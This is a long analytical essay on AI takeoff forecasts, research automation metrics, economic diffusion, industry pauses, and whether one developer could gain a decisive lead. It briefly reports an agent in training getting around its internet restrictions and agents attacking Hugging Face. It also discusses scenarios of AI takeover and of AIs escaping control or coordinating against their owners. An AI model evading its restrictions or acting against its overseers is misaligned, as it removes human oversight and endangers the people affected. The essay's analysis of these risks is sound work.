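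Early in November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that within days the company said in another filing that it had done so, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. The threshold doesn't require the acceleration to be self-sustaining. Anthropic's chips, staff and spending on AI agents all grew during the period, so a doubling of its pace doesn't show what would have happened if they had stayed fixed.

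### Measuring how much research AI does

Laboratories also publish figures for how much of their research AI carries out. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work largely end to end under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in the models' judgement would affect the figures.

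Even an accurate estimate of the share of work done by AI would not measure how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Helping people with the other 74% could matter much more, and METR found that such help was the main source of the speed-up. A rising share is better evidence about how soon people might become unnecessary for most of the work.

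In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the milestone of building an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still direct it and set the priorities. The definition covers the size of the tasks, but not how often the system succeeds at them or how much sooner OpenAI finishes its projects as a result. The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

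Cunningham and colleagues collect several other indicators, which are mixed. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although longer programs aren't necessarily better. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's choices were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. Recent models generally outperform people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on well-defined optimization problems, but they still usually fail at complex debugging.

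AI is strongest where a computer can score the result, and the most important contributions to training still come from people. One would expect this pattern at the start of a narrow acceleration or a growth spurt. METR saw no shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data serious enough to prevent further progress in the following 12 months. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

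### What data would settle the question?

A laboratory could measure the number missing from the 15% calculation by randomly assigning its newest model to some research teams and the previous model to others, then comparing how much progress they made. If the models were two points apart on Epoch's index, the teams with the newer one would have to be about 32% more productive to reach the threshold. The trial would need to run long enough for teams to finish research projects, because counting code or completed experiments would miss the time spent waiting or pursuing ideas that fail.

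Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to find out whether experiments are holding research back. Laboratories could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. They also ask companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI. With several years of this data, economists could estimate how much of any acceleration would remain if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

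To tell a broad acceleration from a narrow one, researchers would also need to measure repeatedly work that is hard to score, such as planning a long project or choosing a research question to pursue. The benchmarks behind METR's estimate include little such work.

Much of the other information already exists. Anthropic gave METR historical data on algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, training compute and spending on AI agents, which covers a large part of what Cunningham and colleagues request. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. That report will be more informative if Anthropic includes the figures it removed from METR's report.

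## How long would a takeoff last, in AI and in the wider economy?

When METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, several forecasters moved their dates for the takeoff to 2027 or 2028. Their forecasts are mostly about AI capabilities. The takeoff in economic impact could last much longer, because it also depends on how quickly people can build factories, change laws and reorganise firms. Companies and governments can choose to slow either takeoff.

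### From automated research to superintelligence

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They measured progress in years at the recent pace, which includes gains from adding chips. The result depends on three uncertain numbers: how much faster software improves as soon as AI takes over (their central guess was about eightfold), the returns to software research (r), and how far today's software is from the best possible. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

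The two outcomes require very different rates of software improvement. As a rough calculation, suppose again that effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, with software efficiency tripling. Software then accounts for 42% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If AI makes software improve eight times as fast and that pace holds, a year brings 3.4 years' worth of progress. The three-year outcome therefore needs no self-sustaining acceleration. To get ten years' worth of progress in a year, software would have to improve about 24 times as fast on average, and its efficiency would rise about 200-billion-fold. Progress would almost certainly have to keep accelerating, and software might reach its limits first.

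*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a faster takeoff. The forecast behind it has four milestones, each with an estimate of how much faster AI algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone.

| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all coding better than the best engineers | March 2027 | 5 times |
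| AI does all AI research better than the best researchers | August 2027 | 25 times |
| AI is far better than the best researchers at AI research | November 2027 | 250 times |
| AI is far better than the best people at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

The forecasters estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI's help, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, suppose people would need four years for a step, and the speed-up from AI grows from fivefold to 25-fold along the way. If the speed-up rises by the same percentage with each equal amount of progress, the step takes just under five months.

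The last two speeds are possible only if experiments don't hold research back. If a shortage of chips limited research to 30 times its normal speed, AI couldn't make it 250 times as fast, but the takeoff could still be short.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with what had happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027. Without counting any help from AI, they expected slower growth in chips and staff to delay it further.

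### The forecasts of November 2026

The group's forecasts moved in the other direction during 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The large change came five days after METR's report on Anthropic.

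Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when two milestones will arrive. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly an AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is a top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. All the forecasters expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that the more general AI will arrive before 2028, so they consider it quite possible that the two will arrive only months apart.

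In August, Kokotajlo gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

The group combined several methods. "Research taste" in the table is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
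| Extend the productivity gains that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research gain from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself. If those sources overstate how much AI is helping, the methods will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

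The February 2027 date has a further weakness. Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They then discarded the simulated futures that didn't match this speed-up, and the rest had a median of February 2027. This is reasonable if the model is sound, but getting a result that was so unlikely under the model is also a reason to doubt it. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. They called their analysis of what had gone wrong highly preliminary.

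In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the trends themselves. Using data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI at work, he finds that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. From June to October, the length of tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

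Naam's data come from real work, so they are more relevant to the economy than scores on tidy test problems. But he used little data from Anthropic, where METR found the speed-up. AI progress could be accelerating there while the work he measured at other companies improved more slowly. His evidence is stronger against forecasts that extend benchmark trends than against an estimate of how much faster one laboratory is improving its models.

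The blogger thezvi also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He points out that a small difference in how fast progress accelerates can change the date a lot.

### Christiano's change of mind

Paul Christiano's shift was the most striking, because he had long been the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the chance of AI taking over in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Christiano had recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation but was speaking for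 himself.

He gave a longer horizon in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto that month. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, much of it after the first year. He compared the odds to a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He said all such numbers are personal judgements, because no quantitative model or set of similar past events supports them.

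*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports that he had changed his mind within about two months because of METR's report and how well AI had begun to do research in mathematics and computer science. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (BetaKit, 2026) reports his argument that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had brought. He asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning.

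Mathematics is close to the best case for such a surge, because computers can check proofs and mathematicians don't need a laboratory. Christiano accepted that machine learning is messier and more limited by compute, but noted that companies are investing far more in automating it. He thought ten years' worth of further progress was reasonably likely before any slowdown, and he saw no evidence that a slowdown would come within four years.

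In 2023, Christiano put the chance of extremely powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. He now says AI has moved "way faster than I anticipated". This mainly changes his timelines, but it also affects his view of takeoff. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled within the following year or two, there would be no time for the four-year doubling that his 2018 test of a slow takeoff requires. The takeoff could still meet that test if the economy took many years to respond.

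He had also argued that weaker AI would have large commercial effects before anyone built superintelligence, and that view has held up better. His 2021 forecast for OpenAI's Codex implied annual revenue of at most a few hundred million dollars by 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April that Claude Code alone had passed $2.5 billion. Sales grew much faster than he expected, but they did come before superintelligence.

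### Forecasters who expect more time

According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. Many of them became alarmed at once, but they belong to a small circle and were reacting to the same report, so their alarm adds little to the evidence in that report. Cotra, one of the most alarmed, agreed that the debate urgently needs far more and better evidence.

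A paper from September 2026 was more cautious about dates. Its more than 20 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports that, by some tentative extrapolations in the paper, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take people months. That would be an important step towards automating all AI research, and Pachocki and Clark help run companies that are trying to take it.

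Other forecasters expect human-level AI to be decades away. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert answered 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. These dates are for the arrival of human-level AI, not the length of a takeoff. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

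Scott Alexander's answers fall between these groups. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25% chance that AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He doesn't know how fast AI will improve itself after that, and doubts that anyone else does. Nobody has observed research with far more talent than compute, so progress could fizzle out or accelerate sharply.

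### Davidson's model of AI and the economy

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy tried to explain both kinds of takeoff with one model. The model starts with the amount of computation needed to train an AI that could do every cognitive task. His best guess was 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He guessed that training an AI able to do 20% of these tasks would take 10,000 times less computation.

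Developers close this distance by increasing effective compute, which the model breaks into three parts:

effective compute = spending on training × operations per dollar × software efficiency

As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of tasks, both in the general economy and in research on chips and software. People still do the remaining tasks, which can slow overall progress. Investors who see what AI can earn then spend more on training, while AI's research helps make chips cheaper and software better. All three changes raise effective compute further, which allows more automation.

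His best guesses imply that AI will be able to do every cognitive task in about 2043, roughly three years after it can do 20% of them. He gave this period about a 10% chance of lasting less than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten.

The length of a takeoff depends on the gap between the two training requirements and on how fast effective compute grows. The table shows how long it takes to cross gaps of different sizes at two growth rates. It holds each rate constant, which Davidson's model does not. The first is the 13.5-fold growth used above, and the second assumes progress is twice as fast.

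| Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | 13.5-fold growth a year | 180-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.8 years | 0.9 years |
| 10,000 times | 3.5 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.3 years | 2.7 years |

The assumed requirement affects the date even more. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ operations. Growth of 13.5-fold a year for six years would take effective compute to roughly 2 × 10³⁰. At that rate, it would pass Davidson's 20% mark around the start of 2028 and his 100% mark in about 2031, some twelve years earlier than he predicted. If his requirement were a thousand times lower, effective compute would reach the 100% mark more than two and a half years sooner still.

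A lower requirement can also shorten the takeoff. Suppose AI needs only 10³³ operations to do every cognitive task, and the AI of 2026 can't yet do even 20% of them. The gap between doing 20% and doing all of them is then at most about 500-fold, and crossing it would take under two and a half years at the same rate.

Effective compute has grown faster than Davidson expected, so his dates are outdated, but his model is still useful for showing which assumptions they depend on. The model also combines all "cognitive tasks" into a single total, which hides the possibility that AI takes over AI research while it is still poor at much of the work in a school or a law firm. The capabilities takeoff could then come well before the economic one.

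### Why the economy may take longer

Even if an AI could design a better engine in an hour, somebody would still have to cast the metal, test the engine and build a plant to produce it. Kokotajlo, who expects a very fast capabilities takeoff, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that physical embodiment and infrastructure would be the main bottleneck once human-level AI exists in data centres. Robots are an obvious way to do this physical work, but companies would first have to build a great many of them. If the industry started with 100,000 robots and doubled its stock every year, it would take about 13 years to reach a billion.

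Chips are a bottleneck for both kinds of takeoff. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, and it depends on machines from a handful of suppliers. If AI could do most office work in 2028 but there were only enough chips to run a tenth of the AI workers employers wanted, high prices would restrict AI workers to the most valuable jobs.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for slow change in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the adoption of those products, each of which moves at its own pace. A new model may appear within months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to find a suitable task, test the system on patients, retrain staff and settle who is liable for errors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

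Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical comparison is electricity. Factory owners gained little when they replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and changed how people worked, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that much useful knowledge comes from trying things in the real world. A faster thinker can propose more drugs, but still has to wait five years to learn how a drug affects patients over five years.

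This argument is strong for AI that firms must learn to use as a tool, but weaker for AI that could replace a remote employee directly. A company wouldn't have to redesign its factory floor to hire a thousand accountants who already knew its software. Such an AI could also help other firms reorganise, write their applications to regulators and train their staff. The comparison with electricity depends on people continuing to do this work at human speed.

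Alexander defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under three years and a 50% chance that it will be under ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most of the jobs where they were useful, and AI has so far spread faster by nearly every measure.

Adoption figures from 2026 show growth, but no sudden takeover of work. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to a Census survey cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If the odds that a firm uses AI kept rising at that rate, the share would reach 80% in about seven years. The consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting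 any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

These surveys describe the AI of 2026, so they can't show how fast firms would adopt a system that could do a whole job. They also don't distinguish firms that use AI for one task from firms that use it throughout their operations. They are still good evidence that better models alone don't quickly change what most firms earn.

### The case for rapid industrial growth

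MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that technology could advance very quickly even without a software intelligence explosion. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, they expect about a century's worth of progress in a decade, even if companies stopped adding compute and algorithms improved more slowly than before. They reason that the number of human researchers grows slowly, while the supply of AI researchers could grow enormously within a few years. If AI speeds up research further, they think a century of progress might take only a few years.

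New technology still has to be turned into physical goods. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Davidson describe how this could happen in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, so that someone with little training could assemble a machine by following instructions through a headset. Later, robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories. The number and skills of workers limit how fast today's economy can grow, but an economy run by robots could make its own workers.

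The pace would then depend on how long robots and factories took to produce the equivalent of themselves. If that took a year, industrial output could double every year for as long as energy and raw materials lasted. Starting with existing factories would save a lot of time. An industry that converted car plants to make ten million robots in its first year would need fewer than seven doublings to reach a billion, about half as many as one that began with 100,000.

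In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, world leaders agree to delay superintelligence, but less capable AI still transforms industry. Real output grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%, according to a summary in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. Five years of 100% growth would multiply output 32-fold.

Faster, Please!, a newsletter on technology and growth, accepts that superintelligence may come soon but finds these economics implausible. In an interview in the same issue, the writer Sebastian Mallaby says he expects firms to take time to rebuild themselves around AI, and notes that driverless taxis have taken longer than early promises suggested. The objection is strongest for the early years, when people would still own the land, issue the permits and buy the products. It is weaker once robots can build most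 of what other robots need, but nobody knows how many years of ordinary delays will come first.

### How far speed is a choice

All of these forecasts include an assumption about what people will do. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one-in-three chance applies only if developers don't slow down. Suppose it would take ten years of research at today's pace to get from the first fully automated laboratory to superintelligence. At ten times today's pace, the takeoff would last a year. If governments limited laboratories to three times today's pace, it would last more than three years.

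Developers have already shown that they can pause briefly. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. It stopped more of its work in September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, and shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By late November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. The pauses delayed the work by weeks or months but did not change the direction of the research.

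A short pause would delay more progress during a rapid takeoff than it would today. If research were running at ten times today's pace, a two-week pause would delay about five months' worth of progress at the current rate. But it would give outsiders only two more weeks to respond, so a government that needed a year to write and enforce rules would gain little.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more lasting measures: outside evaluators inside AI companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei set out what he thinks AI legislation should include in a second essay.

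An agreement on the pace of AI development needs a way to measure it. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI published how perplexity had fallen over time for its base models, which are produced by the first and largest stage of training, and asked other companies to do the same.

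Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as most benchmarks. But a base model's score doesn't reflect anything the developer does afterwards, including the reinforcement learning behind much of AI's recent progress in programming and mathematics, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its finished models far more capable. Companies would also have to test on the same text and count its tokens in the same way for their scores to be comparable.

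Outside evaluators could look for such gaps if companies let them see enough. Anthropic has promised six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and OpenAI has agreed to some form of embedded evaluation. Mother Jones notes that, unlike bank examiners' access, this access still depends on company policy.

Christiano wants laboratories to stop improving their algorithms now and not resume until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that a company that waited until it had built a dangerous system might no longer be able to slow down, because somebody could steal the system and carry on. Lifland and colleagues also favour a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement. They think that if a company built a superhuman researcher soon, China could probably steal the method for training it.

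Waiting to pause also has advantages, because developers would know more about the dangerous systems later, and a pause of fixed length would delay more progress once research was faster. But waiting helps only if developers notice in time that they should stop and are still able to. Christiano doubts that companies and governments are yet good enough at assessing risk to notice in time.

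## Will one actor pull far ahead, or will several stay level?

A laboratory that pauses alone gives up some of its lead, and in a rapid takeoff even a short lead could matter a great deal. Whether a lead would be enough to dominate everyone else depends on how quickly rivals can catch up and on who counts as a rival.

### What counts as a pole?

Political scientists call each centre of power a pole. Imagine that two American companies and one Chinese company are far ahead of everyone else in AI, and each runs a million copies of its own best model. This world has two poles if we count states, three if we count companies, and three million if we count running AIs. If the American government took over both American companies, there would be only two independent developers, but the balance between the two states would not change. If the two states then formed a lasting alliance, there would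 be one pole. There would also be one if all the AIs escaped human control and worked together, whoever owned the data centres.

A reasonable rule is to treat a group as one pole if its members act together on matters that rivals would fight over. Under this rule, copies of a model that follow competing owners' instructions are separate poles, as Grace argued, but they would become a single pole if they began to coordinate against their owners.

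People who disagree about polarity are sometimes counting different kinds of actor. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo reports that Christiano found it plausible that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo had imagined a company gaining control of the American government through AI-enhanced lobbying and activism rather than fighting it, probably after the company's own AIs had taken control of the company. Someone counting states would see no change in the number of poles until very late.

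In a draft paper on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define a multipolar world by counting only AIs that seek power for themselves. Three companies with obedient AIs would therefore not make the world multipolar, however fiercely they competed.

### How much is a lead worth?

Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one ahead of the other by a fixed amount of time. The leader's advantage is:

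advantage = 2^(lead / doubling time)

A three-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every six months, 8 times if it doubles every month, and 64 times if it doubles every half-month.

| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every half-month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 8 times | 64 times |
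| 12 months | 4 times | 4,096 times | about 17 million times |

By the same formula, if the leader pauses for two weeks while its rival continues, its relative advantage falls by about 5% if capability doubles every six months, and by half if capability doubles every two weeks.

If progress is accelerating, the leader's advantage grows even though its rival stays the same number of months behind. In the earlier example with returns to software research of r = 2, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and each later one takes 81% as long as the one before. A developer three months ahead starts with a 1.4-fold advantage. After ten doublings, its advantage is about 6.5-fold, and after twenty it would be about 660-fold, if the equation still held. For this reason, Ord warns that AI systems that improve their successors would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. If progress is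 slowing, the advantage shrinks instead. With r = 0.86, the same three-month lead gives only a 1.2-fold advantage after ten doublings.

An advantage in capability doesn't give an equal advantage in power. If capability means software efficiency, an eightfold advantage lets the leader run eight times as many AI workers on the same chips, but a rival with eight times as many chips would have just as many. Additional workers also duplicate one another's efforts, so with λ = 0.6, eight times as many researchers make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Outside research, power depends on factories, soldiers, territory and allies, which a developer can't double every month. A country with a tenth of its enemy's nuclear warheads may still have enough to deter an attack.

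A small advantage in capability can also be decisive, for example if it is just enough for the leader to break into all of its rival's computers. Kokotajlo therefore suggests measuring power by who would win. He borrows chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland. This measures power directly, but nobody knows how many points an eightfold lead in AI would be worth.

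### Could a leader keep its lead?

Bostrom argues that one project is more likely to pull far ahead if the takeoff is short compared with the project's head start. Countries that raced to build nuclear weapons or large rockets usually finished months or years apart. If AI projects are spaced similarly and the takeoff lasts a few days, the first project will complete its takeoff before the second begins. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, a head start of a few months hardly matters, and many others will have time to join in. If the takeoff lasts about as long as the head start, one project could pull far ahead or several could stay level.

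Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could leave one project able to take over the world. He began with Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would very likely have defeated the whole world of 1910. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, a lead of between four months and three years should be decisive if progress were 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo said he was no historian, and sinking the world's fleets is easier than governing the world. But the claim that faster progress makes short leads more valuable doesn't depend on these examples.

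A common objection to the idea that one project could get far ahead is that it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's model it doesn't have to, because each project can publish its discoveries or hoard them, and everyone can use whatever others publish. Suppose other developers publish 90 ideas a year, and the leader makes 10 and hoards them. After five years the leader can use 500 ideas, and a rival that relies on published work can use 450. The leader is ahead even though it made only a tenth of the discoveries.

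Kokotajlo expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, yet the Soviet Union needed four more years to build its own bomb. He also thought investors or a government could support a leading laboratory for about five years while it kept its best work to itself. He saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in a gradual takeoff.

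In his illustration, the leader starts a year ahead, but its lead shrinks to six months midway through the takeoff. He wrote that this would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years in the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard, a six-month lead is decisive only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

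He later found a more serious mistake. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has hoarded 300 ideas and its rival discovers 100 a year, so the rival is three years behind. If everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, the rival can discover the same 300 ideas in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 3,000.

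Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If each car relies on its own engine, which represents research that a project keeps to itself, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of their acceleration came from a strong wind behind both of them, which represents published research, the second car would speed up at almost the same moment as the first, and the gap in seconds would become much smaller.

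Suppose the doubling time falls from six months to one. If the leader relies on its own discoveries and stays three months ahead, the formula above implies that its advantage rises from 1.4 times to 8 times. If nearly all progress is shared, so that its lead also shrinks sixfold, to half a month, its advantage stays at 1.4 times. Whether the leader pulls further ahead therefore depends mainly on how much of the acceleration comes from inside its own project.

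Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a takeoff spread over many developers makes a decisive advantage harder to keep. He still thought such an advantage was probably more likely than in earlier periods, because the ways ideas spread through society wouldn't speed up as much as AI research. He also thought a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage, but he gave no calculation for the 30% figure.

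The leader's own research capacity could become more important as AI does more of the research, because a developer's AI researchers run on its chips. Rivals can copy an idea in a day but can't copy a data centre. A company with half the world's chips could run about as many AI researchers as everyone else together, if their software were equally efficient. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that if AI can do most labour, the amount of AI a country can run will matter to its economic power much as its labour force does today, even if no country dominates the rest.

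But concentrated compute doesn't always help the leader in software. A company three months behind with four times as many chips can run more AI workers than the leader while capability doubles every six months, but only half as many once it doubles every month.

A developer can also keep its best model for its own researchers, leaving customers, including rival laboratories, with an older one. The developer might lose a lot of revenue and have less money for chips, so withholding the model makes most sense when it is worth more as a researcher than as a product. That becomes more likely as AI takes over more of the research.

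### How rivals could catch up

Robin Hanson has long doubted that one project could pull far ahead of all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

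Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that keeps its best tools secret and uses them to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 his team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at building tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his broader evidence, including that academic progress, measured by citations to each paper, doesn't come in large lumps in any field.

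Engelbart's computers couldn't do research themselves, so his case is weak evidence about a company whose tools can. Yudkowsky thought this kind of feedback was the difference between Engelbart's failure and the success of human brains. But Hanson's point about small insights still matters if AI researchers need them too, because a competitor can pick up many of them without learning the leader's most important secret.

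Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far ahead the winner of a technological race finishes. Leaks, shared standards, antitrust law and dependence on one another's products keep competitors close together. The gap widens when resources are unequal, when early wins make later wins easier, and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own work. Hanson noted that farming and industry had spread among many groups, whereas one early form of life seems to have eliminated every other. He attributed the difference mainly to leaks.

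Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about whether AI systems could share what they had learned. Yudkowsky thought that different designs would make this very difficult, since two AIs that had each learned to recognise an apple would store the knowledge in different forms. Hanson expected developers to settle on common standards, and he thought groups that shared improvements would beat those that started from scratch.

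Modern AI partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A network's weights are of little direct use in a network with a different structure, as Yudkowsky's argument implies. But developers can get around this through distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which works even if the two models have different structures. Hanson dismissed as fantasy the idea that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level AI. Developers have come much closer to this than he expected, but they did it by training models on enormous amounts of human writing, which fits his view that AI would have to inherit human knowledge. Much of that writing is available to every developer, so it gives the leader little lasting advantage.

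Ideas can spread in several other ways, which give rivals different things. An employee who moves to a rival can bring a training method but not the chips to use it. Someone who steals the leader's model weights can run the model at once but may not know how to train its successor. Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, so outsiders can't distill a model that its developer keeps to itself. Anyone can download open-weight models. If the best of these is six months behind the leader, anyone with enough chips can stay within six months of the leader, as long as that model's developer keeps releasing new versions.

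Secrecy has often failed over long periods. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo replies that an entire economy leaks far more than one AI project, and that thieves had decades to steal from Britain. His reply is strongest for a short takeoff. If capability doubles every month and it takes a year to steal and reproduce a method, capability will have doubled twelve times before the thief can use it. Stealing a complete set of weights can take much less time, and it would erase the leader's advantage in models in a single day.

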